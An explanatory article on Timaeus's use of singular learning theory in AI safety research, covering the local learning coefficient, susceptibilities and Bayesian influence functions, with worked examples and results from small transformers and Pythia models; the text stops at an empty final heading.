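# Timaeus and singular learning theory: linking training data to the internal structure of neural networks

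## The claim, and the measure of complexity it rests on

Timaeus is a nonprofit research organisation that applies singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, to AI safety. It studies neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts its training data. Since nobody writes the resulting program by hand, researchers try to explain its behaviour by finding the training examples that caused it (training-data attribution) or the computations inside the network that carry it out (mechanistic interpretability). Timaeus claims that singular learning theory connects these two kinds of explanation closely enough that researchers can obtain both from the same measurements.

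The induction circuit, a small mechanism in language models, illustrates the problem of linking training data to internal structure. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, which contain attention heads, units that carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described how heads in different layers work together to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains "Anna Kowalska" and, some lines later, "Anna" again, with each name a single token. At "Kowalska", a previous-token head in an early layer records that the token before it was "Anna". At the second "Anna", an induction head in a later layer finds the position with this record and raises the probability that the token there, "Kowalska", comes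 next. Together these heads form the induction circuit. We can explain the prediction mechanistically, by describing the heads, or from the data, by pointing to the many training texts in which names, phrases and variable names recur. Both explanations are correct, but neither by itself shows how the repetition in the texts produced the heads.

Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, proposed using singular learning theory for this. Jesse Hoogland, the executive director of Timaeus, credited him with the agenda in an interview with Filan, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*. Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and colleagues built Timaeus around that agenda. Timaeus reported in early 2025 that it had begun in October 2023 with four people and $145,000, and had grown to eight people with about $2.5 million for the year. In mid-2026 Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden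 and their colleague Marco Cozzi founded a larger nonprofit with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and members of the institute's alignment team. It launched as Sequent and then became Resolution. Singular learning theory is one of several approaches it is pursuing. The founders expect to use the theory to tell when to intervene in training, and other methods to decide what behaviour to aim for.

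*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) claims that four kinds of structure form a chain. Structure in the data, such as the repetition of names, determines the geometry of the loss landscape, which is the training loss as a function of all the network's weights. That geometry shapes the learning process, including the order in which abilities appear. The learning process determines the trained model's internal structure, its circuits, which determ, in turn, how the model behaves, including on inputs unlike its training data. The paper argues for studying the whole chain because most alignment techniques work by choosing training data, so they affect behaviour only through the links in between. Two networks can do equally well on the training set but compute their answers differently, and then give different answers on new inputs.

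Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, similarly described the aim as predicting how AI systems learn and generalise by relating data to internal structure. This picture is fairly general, and the theory adds a way to measure the geometry.

### Weights that make no difference

Bayesian inference treats the right weights as unknown and spreads probability over all the candidates. It begins with a prior, a distribution chosen before seeing any data. After n examples, it multiplies the prior probability of each setting of the weights by the probability that setting gives to the examples, then rescales the results to sum to one, which produces the posterior. If the loss L(w) is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct answers, the posterior at weights w is proportional to the prior times exp(−nL(w)). Because the loss is multiplied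 by n, a small difference in loss becomes a large difference in probability once there are enough examples.

Classical statistics describes this process well for regular models. A model is regular if different weights always give different functions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite, which means roughly that a small step in any direction changes the model's predictions (Lau, Furman and colleagues, *The Local Learning Coefficient*, 2023). Under these conditions the posterior narrows to a bell-shaped peak around a single best point. Models that break either condition, including neural networks, are singular. In a common type of network, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving the weights coming out of it leaves the network's function unchanged, so its best solutions form lines, surfaces or more complicated shapes. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning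 Theory*, a December 2025 blog post from outside the group, describes these symmetries as using up parameters, so that the network has fewer effective parameters than a plain count suggests.

In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet told Filan that this scaling symmetry is boring because it is present throughout the network's weight space, and that the interesting degeneracy is the kind that differs between solutions. For example, if a solution ignores an attention head's output, most of that head's weights can change without affecting the loss, whereas a solution that relies on the head constrains them.

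### Counting the near-optimal weights

The local learning coefficient (LLC), usually written λ, measures how much of this freedom a particular solution has. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe, who developed singular learning theory, defined a global version for a whole model, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to the neighbourhood of one trained network. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near the trained weights w\* whose loss is at most ε above the loss at w\*. The LLC measures how fast V(ε) shrinks as ε goes to zero.

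If a model has a single weight and its loss is w², the allowed weights satisfy w² < ε, so they run from −√ε to √ε and the volume is 2ε^(1/2). The coefficient λ is the exponent of ε, which is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the allowed weights run from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by only 10. The second solution is simpler in the sense that a wider range of weights remains allowed.

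In general, V(ε) behaves like a constant times ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2. An unused weight adds nothing to λ, and a weight that affects the loss only to fourth order adds 1/4, so λ is like half the number of effective parameters, with some parameters counting as less than one. λ also measures information, since halving an already small error takes about λ more bits of precision in the weights. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that steepness does not affect λ. The losses 100w² and w² have the same λ, so the familiar picture of wide and narrow valleys is a poor guide to it.

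A function is "simpler" here if it is easier to specify in one particular architecture. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single weight that blends the identity function and a random lookup table. They choose the blend so that the lookup table has a coefficient of 1/16 and the identity function 1/2. By this measure the lookup table is simpler, although the identity function is easier to describe in words. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the ranking may be more sensible in real networks than in this contrived one.

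### Accuracy against complexity

The coefficient matters because a region's posterior probability depends on its volume as well as on its best fit. After n examples, weights whose excess loss is much above 1/n have lost nearly all their probability. What survives around a solution has a volume of about (1/n)^λ. Taking the negative logarithm and adding the cost of the remaining error gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy of a region, here with its leading terms only:

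F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the lowest loss in the region, and the logarithm is natural. The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior probability.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.02 and λ = 5, while solution B has a loss of 0.01 and λ = 50. B is more accurate but much more complex. At 10,000 samples, A's free energy is 200 + 46 = 246 and B's is 100 + 461 = 561, so practically all the probability is on A. B becomes more probable when its accuracy advantage, 0.01n, exceeds its extra complexity penalty, 45 log n, at about 48,600 samples. The change is abrupt. The odds are about 150 to 1 for A at 48,000 samples and more than 400,000 to 1 for B by 50,000.

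If a network's many candidate solutions trade accuracy against complexity in this way, the posterior should stay near one for a while, then move quickly to a more accurate and more complex one, and stay there until the next solution's gain in accuracy outweighs its added complexity. So the theory predicts learning in stages, with λ rising from each stage to the next. Strictly, the prediction concerns a growing number of examples, and applying it to training steps assumes that ordinary training resembles Bayesian inference. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one case where the resemblance held, in which Carroll and colleagues trained small transformers on regression problems. The networks first approached a general solution with a low estimated coefficient, then converged to a memorised solution with a higher one.

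Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also use the formula to warn that a finite amount of data can leave the posterior concentrated on a crude shortcut, even if the behaviour the developers intended fits the training data best.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near the trained network and ask how much worse they do. They sample from a local posterior, proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²). The second term penalises distance from w\* and so keeps the samples in the neighbourhood, with γ setting the strength of the penalty. The factor β, normally 1/log n, softens the influence of the data. The estimate is then

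λ̂ = nβ × (average loss over the local posterior − loss at w\*)

The one-weight examples show why this works. Without the distance penalty, the local posterior for a loss of w² is a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ). The average excess loss equals this variance, so multiplying it by nβ gives 1/2. For w⁴, the average excess loss is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is close to ordinary training with noise added. Starting at w\*, each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them slightly back towards w\*, and adds Gaussian noise. Over many steps, the sampler visits weights roughly in proportion to the local posterior. The researcher averages the loss over these steps, subtracts the loss at w\*, and multiplies by nβ. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps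 for each checkpoint of a small language model, and needed around 200 GPU-hours to cover the whole training run. Timaeus later reported using the method on models with billions of parameters, where a few hundred samples often gave consistent measurements.

The settings need care. Too large a step makes the estimate diverge, and with too weak a penalty the sampler can move to a better solution elsewhere. Every later quantity built on SGLD is sensitive to these settings too.

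The estimate's accuracy depends on the network. Lau and colleagues checked it on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices, because their exact coefficients are known from theory. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. The true coefficient is unknown for transformers and most other practical networks, and the mathematical link between the distance-penalised posterior and the exact coefficient is partly a conjecture.

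In those cases, the estimates can only be used to compare similar networks. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimated coefficient fell and test accuracy rose. Training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

### What the coefficient showed in small transformers

The early evidence on language models came from Timaeus and its academic collaborators. Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters on ordinary text, and estimated the coefficient throughout training. They marked a stage boundary wherever the estimate briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model within each stage.

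| Stage | Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | It learned to predict the next token from the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads developed |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads developed and completed the induction circuit |
| LM5 | after 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

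Repeating the training from other random starting points produced similar boundaries. They are hard to see in the loss curve alone. Murfet conceded to Filan that the curve has small bumps, but said that building a story on them without the other results would have felt like reading tea leaves.

The match between stages and circuits is encouraging, but it is a correlation in a very small model, and Hoogland and colleagues say that a causal link still has to be established. Another difficulty is that the coefficient fell during LM3, whereas the trade-off worked through above makes it rise. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, on regression problems, and the coefficient fell over two long stages there too. The free-energy formula allows λ to fall at constant loss, since that also lowers F, but they call a full theoretical account an open problem.

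We can't tell from a single number for the whole network which part is changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient for each attention head separately, with all other weights held fixed. They did this throughout training in the same kind of two-layer model. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the resulting curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions. In the second layer, heads that had memorised many multigrams (common groups of tokens, sometimes with gaps) ended with higher coefficients than heads with simple rules such as induction.

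Wang and colleagues then measured the coefficients on different data. The model's two induction heads had almost identical coefficients on the training text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code, which suggested that it had specialised further. To check, they disabled each head in turn and examined the predictions that suffered most. The head with the higher coefficient on code mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. The group later developed this kind of comparison between datasets into susceptibilities, which measure how a component responds to small shifts in the data.

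The same measurements of the coefficient also led to a previously undescribed circuit, which other interpretability methods then confirmed. From about LM3 onwards, first-layer multigram heads appeared to lose information about simple multigrams. Experiments that disabled heads, or interrupted the signal between particular heads, indicated that these first-layer heads had begun to support second-layer heads in harder tasks such as closing nested brackets. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their estimates are exact, but they expect them to rank the heads correctly.

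### Finite data and many dimensions

The theorems behind the coefficient all describe a limit in which the network stays fixed and the number of examples goes to infinity. Dmitry Vaintrob, who has measured the coefficient in small networks, argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that real networks may be far from this limit. They have so many parameters that the error of the approximation at finite data can be very large, in the worst case exponential in something like the number of parameters.

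Vaintrob adds that exact degeneracy is fragile. Suppose the loss in the earlier example is changed slightly to w⁴ + 0.001w². Close enough to zero, the squared term dominates, so the true coefficient is 1/2. At any excess loss well above a millionth, the fourth-power term dominates, and the volume shrinks as though the coefficient were 1/4. A sampler working at realistic precision would give an estimate near 1/4, which describes the landscape it explored but is not the local learning coefficient.

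Vaintrob offers two cases in which the gap seems to matter. The first is networks that learn modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock). A different theory, from physics, predicts their free energy correctly, and its leading term comes from the combined behaviour of many neurons rather than from a single degenerate point. The second is the approximation of a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. Singular learning theory needs a clear separation between directions that matter and directions that do not. In matrices from trained networks, the importance of directions declines gradually, and by Vaintrob's calculation the theory then gets even the general form of the free energy's growth wrong.

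Murfet had already accepted part of this. He told Filan in 2024 that the formula's lower-order terms are unknown, and that it was unclear whether its predictions about stages apply to very large models. The reply to the objection, which Vaintrob himself supports, is that the estimate is meaningful without the limit, because it measures how much the loss rises when noise of a given strength disturbs the weights. Physicists have long used the corresponding quantity, heat capacity, for systems with no singularities. Vaintrob considers several of Timaeus's empirical results very good when the estimate is interpreted this way.

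This seems right to me as a defence of the measurements, and it has a price.

If the estimate is not the theoretical coefficient, the free-energy theorem no longer guarantees that the posterior will favour a solution with a lower estimate. Support for using the estimate then has to come from checks such as those of Wang and colleagues, who disabled the attention heads they had identified using the coefficient and checked which predictions got worse.

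## Susceptibilities: how a part of the network responds to a change in the data

A susceptibility is the rate at which some property of a network component changes as the data shifts slightly towards code, legal text or one particular token. Susceptibilities provide a systematic way to make the kind of comparison between datasets that distinguished the small transformer's two induction heads.

The idea comes from physics. To learn about a material's internal structure, a physicist can place it in a weak magnetic field and measure how its magnetisation changes. The change per unit of field is the magnetic susceptibility. It is positive if the material's response reinforces the field and negative if the response opposes it. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang et al., 2025), a Timaeus paper, applies the same method to neural networks, with a shift in the data in place of the field and a quantity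 measured on one component in place of the magnetisation.

### From a derivative to a covariance

The quantity they track, called the observable, is the excess loss φ(w) = L(w) − L(w\*) when only the component's weights can change and the rest of the network keeps its trained values. For an attention head, *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes the average of φ over the local posterior as reflecting how much slack the head has. Multiplying this average by nβ gives the head's estimated local learning coefficient, so a susceptibility is roughly the rate at which that coefficient changes with the data.

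Now suppose a fraction h of the training distribution is replaced by a probe distribution, such as code. The loss becomes L + hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the probe minus the loss on the original data. The posterior shifts too, and with it the average of φ. Writing ⟨φ⟩ₕ for the average after the shift, the susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) × the derivative of ⟨φ⟩ₕ with respect to h, at h = 0

Taken literally, this calls for a new posterior for every probe. A short calculation avoids that. The shifted posterior is the original one multiplied by exp(−nβhΔL) and rescaled to sum to one. When h is small, the factor is close to 1 − nβhΔL, so weights that do badly on the probe lose a little probability. Working out the average of φ under these adjusted probabilities gives

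⟨φ⟩ₕ ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − nβh(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩)

The expression in brackets is the covariance of φ and ΔL, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Differentiating and dividing by nβ leaves

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Every average on the right is taken over the original posterior, so a researcher can sample weights near the trained network, record the losses on as many datasets as needed, and compute how the component would respond to each without retraining. The result holds only for small shifts in the data. After a large shift, the trained weights might no longer be near a minimum of the loss, so Baker and colleagues mixed in only 10% of each probe dataset.

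The probe can be as small as one token y in one context x. The per-token susceptibility is the negative of the covariance between the observable φ and that token's relative loss, which is its loss minus the average loss L. Averaging the per-token values over a dataset gives the susceptibility to that dataset. If φ is the loss on another example instead of a component's excess loss, the same formula gives a Bayesian influence function.

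### Expression and suppression

Suppose the sampler visits three settings of a head's weights, and the observable takes the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.2. At the same three settings, one token's relative loss is 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, with a mean of 0.1. The products of the two are 0.04, 0.02 and −0.06, which average to zero. The covariance is 0 − 0.2 × 0.1 = −0.02, and the susceptibility is +0.02. As the head's overall performance gets worse, this token becomes easier to predict. This suggests that the trained head was making the token harder to predict, which Baker and colleagues call suppression.

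A second token has relative losses of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The products average 0.04, so the covariance is +0.02 and the susceptibility is −0.02. Damaging the head makes this token harder to predict, so the head appears to support predicting it, which they call expression.

Before interpreting the signs, Baker and colleagues standardise each head's values by subtracting the head's mean over all tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example the mean is zero, so the signs don't change. If the head's mean over a larger sample were +0.05, the first token's value would become negative and the token would count as expressed. "Suppressed" therefore means suppressed relative to the head's average over all tokens.

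### The response matrix of a small transformer

Baker and colleagues tested the method on the 3-million-parameter transformer from the earlier Timaeus studies, which has two layers of eight attention heads each and no other processing layers. It was trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They took 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets, including patents, emails, legal opinions and mathematics problems, and computed the susceptibility of every head to every token. The results form a response matrix for each layer, with a row for each token and a column for each head.

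They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of columns that account for most of the variation between rows. Each principal component gives every head a weight, called a loading, and every token a score, so it pairs a pattern in the data with a group of heads.

| Principal component | Variance, layer 0 | Variance, layer 1 | How Baker and colleagues read it |
|---|---|---|---|
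| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word segmentation |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | The induction circuit |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Bracket matching |

All the heads load about equally on the first component. Their susceptibilities are generally positive for word endings, closing brackets and repeated sequences, and negative for spaces and the starts of words. Baker and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to divide the stream of tokens into words, as children must do early in learning to speak.

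In the second component, the two induction heads, the two previous-token heads and a head that attends to the current token have positive loadings, and all the other heads have negative ones. In the data, repeated sequences are at one end of the component and word endings are at the other. This suggests that the induction circuit expresses repeated sequences and the other heads suppress them, with the roles reversed for word endings. In three more models trained from different random starting points, the circuit used different heads each time, but its heads again had the positive loadings.

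The third component is less clear. Closing brackets stand out in the data, and three of the five heads with positive loadings were already known to help match brackets. Another of the five seems to specialise in phrasal verbs.

### How far to trust the second component

The result that matters most for Timaeus's claim, the pairing of repeated text with the induction circuit, comes from less than 2% of the variance in one layer and less than 0.5% in the other. This small share does not appear to be noise, because the loadings changed little when Baker and colleagues drew new samples of tokens ten times. They also analysed the heads' responses to whole datasets throughout training. In that analysis, the second component accounted for 10.76% of the variance and picked out the second layer's multigram heads, while the induction heads appeared in the third component. Both analyses separate these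 two kinds of head, but only the first puts the whole induction circuit on one side.

Even that grouping depends on treating the layers separately. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) put all 16 heads into one matrix, and the second component's loadings were broadly positive in the first layer and negative in the second. The circuit's heads still stood out within their own layers, but someone who did not already know the circuit could not have identified it from the signs.

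Some of the dominant first component may also come from how the covariance is estimated. Baker and colleagues average the observable over samples in which only one head's weights vary, but they average the token's relative loss by itself over samples in which all the weights vary. The second average is the same for every head, so it adds a pattern over tokens that all the columns share, which would make the heads look more alike than they are.

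The researchers also knew the answer beforehand. Earlier work had identified the induction heads and bracket heads by disabling them and by other tests, and the researchers chose the six token categories by hand. Recovering a known circuit is a sensible first test, and the experiment is good evidence that susceptibilities can do this. It is weaker evidence that susceptibilities would find an unknown circuit.

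The words "expression" and "suppression" can mislead, because a positive susceptibility is not enough to conclude that a head lowers a token's score. Other interpretability researchers measure suppression by the direct effect of a head's output on the score the model gives each possible next token. Baker and colleagues compared this effect with the average susceptibility for each token and head, and found almost no relation. Even the direction of the slope varied between heads. The direct effect leaves out anything a head does through later layers, which might explain some of the mismatch.

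They answer such doubts with sanity checks. Different datasets produced clearly different responses across heads, and the average of the per-token values for each dataset correlated at 0.958 with the separately measured response to that dataset. The measurements also depended on context. In scientific papers, one head had positive susceptibility to "to" as an ordinary word and negative susceptibility to the same token in a typesetting command for an arrow. Another head distinguished the slash in web addresses from the slash in "either/or" constructions.

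Susceptibilities also had very little correlation with a token's loss, or with the change in loss when the researchers disabled the head. Baker and colleagues take this to mean that the measurement isn't redundant. But it also means that disabling a head, the most familiar test of what it does, gives the per-token readings no direct support. Together, the checks are strong evidence that susceptibilities carry information about the model, and weaker evidence for the names given to their signs. Wang and Murfet later used the matrix in reverse, to choose training data that would speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit.

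### Watching the structure develop

*Embryology of a Language Model*, also by a Timaeus team, followed the same small transformer through training. Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, which give its position in a 16-dimensional space. Wang and colleagues plotted 260,000 of these points with UMAP, a technique that draws high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. They called the resulting long, thin shape a "rainbow serpent" because kinds of token formed coloured stripes along it.

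The induction circuit appeared as a thickening of this shape. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, repeated sequences moved away from the other tokens, and the share of their variance along the second principal component rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. The earlier study had found induction heads developing at about the same time.

In a second change, which was new, some space tokens formed a separate "spacing fin". Tokens further out along the fin tended to follow longer runs of spaces, in a few cases hundreds. Wang and colleagues infer that the model has some way of counting spaces, perhaps spread over many heads. All four training runs produced a fin, although it did not develop the same way in each.

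UMAP can create misleading shapes, so the researchers discarded any feature that disappeared when they changed the number of neighbours UMAP considers. The fin remained. However, they could not explain how the heads would do the counting, and they note that their tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, makes single spaces unusually common. The fin is a promising lead on a new mechanism, but it is much less well understood than the induction circuit.

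### Clusters in larger language models

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the Pile. They did most of their analysis on the 14-million-parameter version. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens across 32 components and linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours. They then searched for clusters of tokens with many links to each other and few to tokens outside the cluster, and found 510.

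Many of the clusters group tokens by role more than by spelling. The opening bracket in a function such as f(x) is in a different cluster from the opening bracket in an answer label such as (a). Conversely, the letters h, u, y, o and w share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign. A language model wrote the cluster labels and the researchers reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, the researchers judged that most had a single theme covering over 90% of their examples.

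Gordon and colleagues also explain why such clusters might form. They break the distribution of next tokens into patterns, such as the tendency of a capitalised word to follow a full stop. A token's susceptibilities are then a weighted sum of the model's responses to these patterns, with weights that depend only on the data. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, so they should lie close together. This explanation links data to internal structure more explicitly than the clusters alone do, but nobody can fully compute the patterns for real text, so the link between a given cluster and a given pattern is a hypothesis.

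The team compared its clusters with features found by a separate method, sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers often use to find what a model represents. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. None was available for Pythia-14M, so the team used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Pythia-70M. The team counted a cluster as matched if some feature was unusually active on at least 80% of the cluster's sampled tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match.

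Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the figure, since several features can be active on one token while each token belongs to at most one cluster. Many clusters also consist largely of one token, and the autoencoders offered tens of thousands of features per layer, so a feature that only detects that token could match the cluster without representing its role. Most matched features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other, randomly chosen clusters, but those clusters would usually contain different tokens, so this check doesn't rule out token detectors. The overlap is encouraging because it suggests that two quite different methods detect similar regularities in text, but it doesn't show whether they identify the same mechanisms.

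The team also tested whether the geometry of the loss landscape, which is central to the theory, affects the results. They repeated the analysis with plain Gaussian noise around the trained weights in place of samples shaped by the loss. The number of clusters fell from 510 to 288, the clusters were smaller on average, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer fell into separate clusters. The geometry therefore contributes to the results, but more than half as many clusters appeared without it, so a fair amount of the structure can be found just by disturbing the weights and seeing which losses change together.

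The clusters from the 14-million-parameter model stayed reasonably coherent in every larger model the team tried, up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when the team searched for clusters from scratch, they found only 249 in the largest model and between 241 and 358 in the others. A larger model should respond to more patterns, so the drop probably reflects the difficulty of sampling and measuring distances in more dimensions. Cost is a smaller obstacle at this scale, since Baker and colleagues estimate that measuring every attention head at one checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-parameter model costs about $5,000.

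### Networks trained on physical data

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applied the method outside language. The team came from Resolution, the Australian science agency CSIRO, and the universities of Melbourne and Monash. Physical data often has a natural quantity to vary, such as temperature or density, so researchers don't need to invent a probe dataset.

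One of their models, with 433,000 parameters, predicted the motion of 64 particles falling and colliding in a box. The researchers shifted the data towards states with larger collision forces and measured the response of all the attention heads together, because the heads carry information between particles. Early in training the susceptibility was positive, meaning more collisions would raise the heads' average loss. It turned negative at about the time the model's errors on colliding particles fell sharply. The same measurement on the whole network stayed flat, so restricting the measurement to the attention heads made the change visible here.

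The other experiment tested a prediction by retraining. A transformer with 15 million parameters learned to generate 16-by-16 grids in which a connected path of occupied squares runs from bottom to top. Some grids had more occupied squares than others. Hitchcock and colleagues looked at the part of the susceptibility due to critical squares, which must be occupied for a path to remain possible. From this they predicted that the model could learn about paths more easily from sparse grids. They then trained new models on different mixtures of sparse and dense grids. Models trained with a larger share of sparse grids learned to produce connected paths sooner, and those trained with a larger share of dense grids took longer.

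This is stronger evidence than a match with a known circuit, because the measurement led to a prediction about training that could have failed. But the observable was the whole model's loss, so the experiment supports using susceptibilities to choose data and does not test what they reveal about individual components. A simpler measure also worked nearly as well. Hitchcock and colleagues compared the direction in which each density pushes the weights with the direction that improves predictions at critical squares. This agreement ranked the densities consistently, but it separated them less cleanly than susceptibilities did and changed sign twice while the model was learning about paths.

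## Bayesian influence functions: tracing behaviour to training examples

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more during training. The behaviour is usually the model's loss on a chosen input, called the query. A negative influence means that giving the example more weight would lower the loss on the query, so the example helps. Influence functions are used for training-data attribution because they link data to behaviour, rather than to a part of the network as susceptibilities do.

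### The classical formula and its missing inverse

The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that this takes one retraining per example, which is infeasible for large language models. Classical influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the effect from the trained weights w\* alone:

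IF = −∇φ(w\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w\*)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the training example's loss, its slope with respect to each weight, and ∇φ is the gradient of the query's loss. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which describes how that loss curves around w\*. Counting the example more heavily in training pushes the weights in the direction that lowers its loss. Multiplying this push by the inverse Hessian gives the shift in the minimum, which is larger in directions where the loss curves gently. Multiplying the shift by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss.

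The inverse exists only if the loss curves in every direction. The loss has no curvature in some directions at the solutions of a singular model, so the formula divides by zero. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant γ to the curvature in every direction.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse. Their project, which Hoogland led and first presented in 2025, considers the query's average loss over the posterior instead of its loss at a single setting of the weights. By the same argument that turned a susceptibility into a covariance, the effect of extra weight on an example is

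BIF = −Cov(ℓ, φ)

In practice, researchers take the covariance over the local posterior. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, describe this quantity as a susceptibility in the physicist's sense, with the query's loss as the observable. It differs from the earlier formula only in a scaling factor and in using the example's own loss instead of its loss relative to the average. The average is not subtracted because the example's extra weight does not replace any other data.

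### One weight, two methods

Suppose a network has a single weight. At the trained value, the query's loss has slope 2, the training example's loss has slope 3, and the total loss has curvature 12. The classical influence is −(2 × 3)/12 = −0.5. In the Bayesian version, the posterior is a bell curve with variance 1/12. If the two losses are close to straight lines over that range, their covariance is 2 × 3 × 1/12 = 0.5. The influence is the negative of this covariance, so it is again −0.5.

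If the curvature is zero, the classical formula is undefined. The Bayesian one is also undefined without a penalty, because nothing confines the posterior. With a localising penalty of strength 6, the posterior has a variance of 1/6 and the influence is −1. The damped classical formula with γ = 6 also gives −1. The table shows the results for other choices.

| Curvature of the loss | Penalty (or damping) | Influence by either method |
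|---|---|---|
| 12 | None | −0.5 |
| 12 | 6 | −0.33 |
| 0 | None | Undefined |
| 0 | 6 | −1 |
| 0 | 3 | −2 |

In a completely flat direction, the penalty alone determines the result. Kreer and colleagues prove that the agreement between the methods is general. If the local posterior is roughly bell-shaped, the leading term of the local BIF is exactly the damped classical influence. The Bayesian method therefore keeps the arbitrary choice that damping introduces.

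The two methods differ when a direction has no curvature at w\* but the loss rises further away. If the total loss is w⁴, the curvature at zero is zero, and the damped classical value still depends entirely on the damping. The rising loss confines the Bayesian posterior even without a penalty, and the Bayesian influence is about −2. This difference is the theoretical case for the Bayesian method, since singular learning theory deals with such landscapes. Whether the method helps in practice depends on how much of a real network's flatness is like this and how well the sampler explores it.

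### Predicting the results of retraining

Kreer and colleagues tested their method on ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They retrained the network 100 times on random subsets of the data. They predicted each retrained network's losses on the test images by adding up the influence scores of the training images in its subset. The linear datamodelling score is the average rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, so 1 means the predictions rank the losses perfectly and 0 means no relation.

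Kreer and colleagues mainly compared the BIF with EK-FAC, a leading approximation to classical influence functions. EK-FAC treats the Hessian one layer at a time and breaks each layer's part into smaller matrices that are easy to invert. The two methods scored about the same. The BIF did slightly better with small datasets, and EK-FAC slightly better with large ones, though within the margin of error. EK-FAC was about five times faster. The BIF's advantage on small datasets may come from its sensitivity to more than curvature, but they say they cannot rule out ordinary approximation errors.

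Both methods' scores varied substantially when the whole experiment was repeated with different random seeds. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples. Part of the variation may come from training. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) notes that conventional attribution predicts what a freshly initialised model would do on average, while a single run also depends on its starting weights and the order of its data. MAGIC, the method it examines, fixes both and computes the influence function for that run exactly, so it would be a more demanding comparison than EK-FAC.

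Large changes to the data are another difficulty, because the formulas describe the effects of tiny ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team outside Timaeus, found in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* that deleting examples chosen with EK-FAC, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects on four language models.

The BIF did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on random halves of a set of Wikipedia passages, again 100 times, and predicted the losses on other passages. The BIF scored 0.110, EK-FAC 0.221, and GradSim, which leaves out the Hessian and just multiplies the two gradients, 0.198. Each score had a standard deviation above 0.1, so the ranking is uncertain, but GradSim did at least as well as the BIF despite ignoring the curvature of the loss landscape, whose geometry the BIF was designed to capture. The BIF's score was also the best from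 a wide search over sampler settings, and someone without the retrained models would have had no way to pick those settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to immature sampling practice and expect to close it.

### Larger models and single tokens

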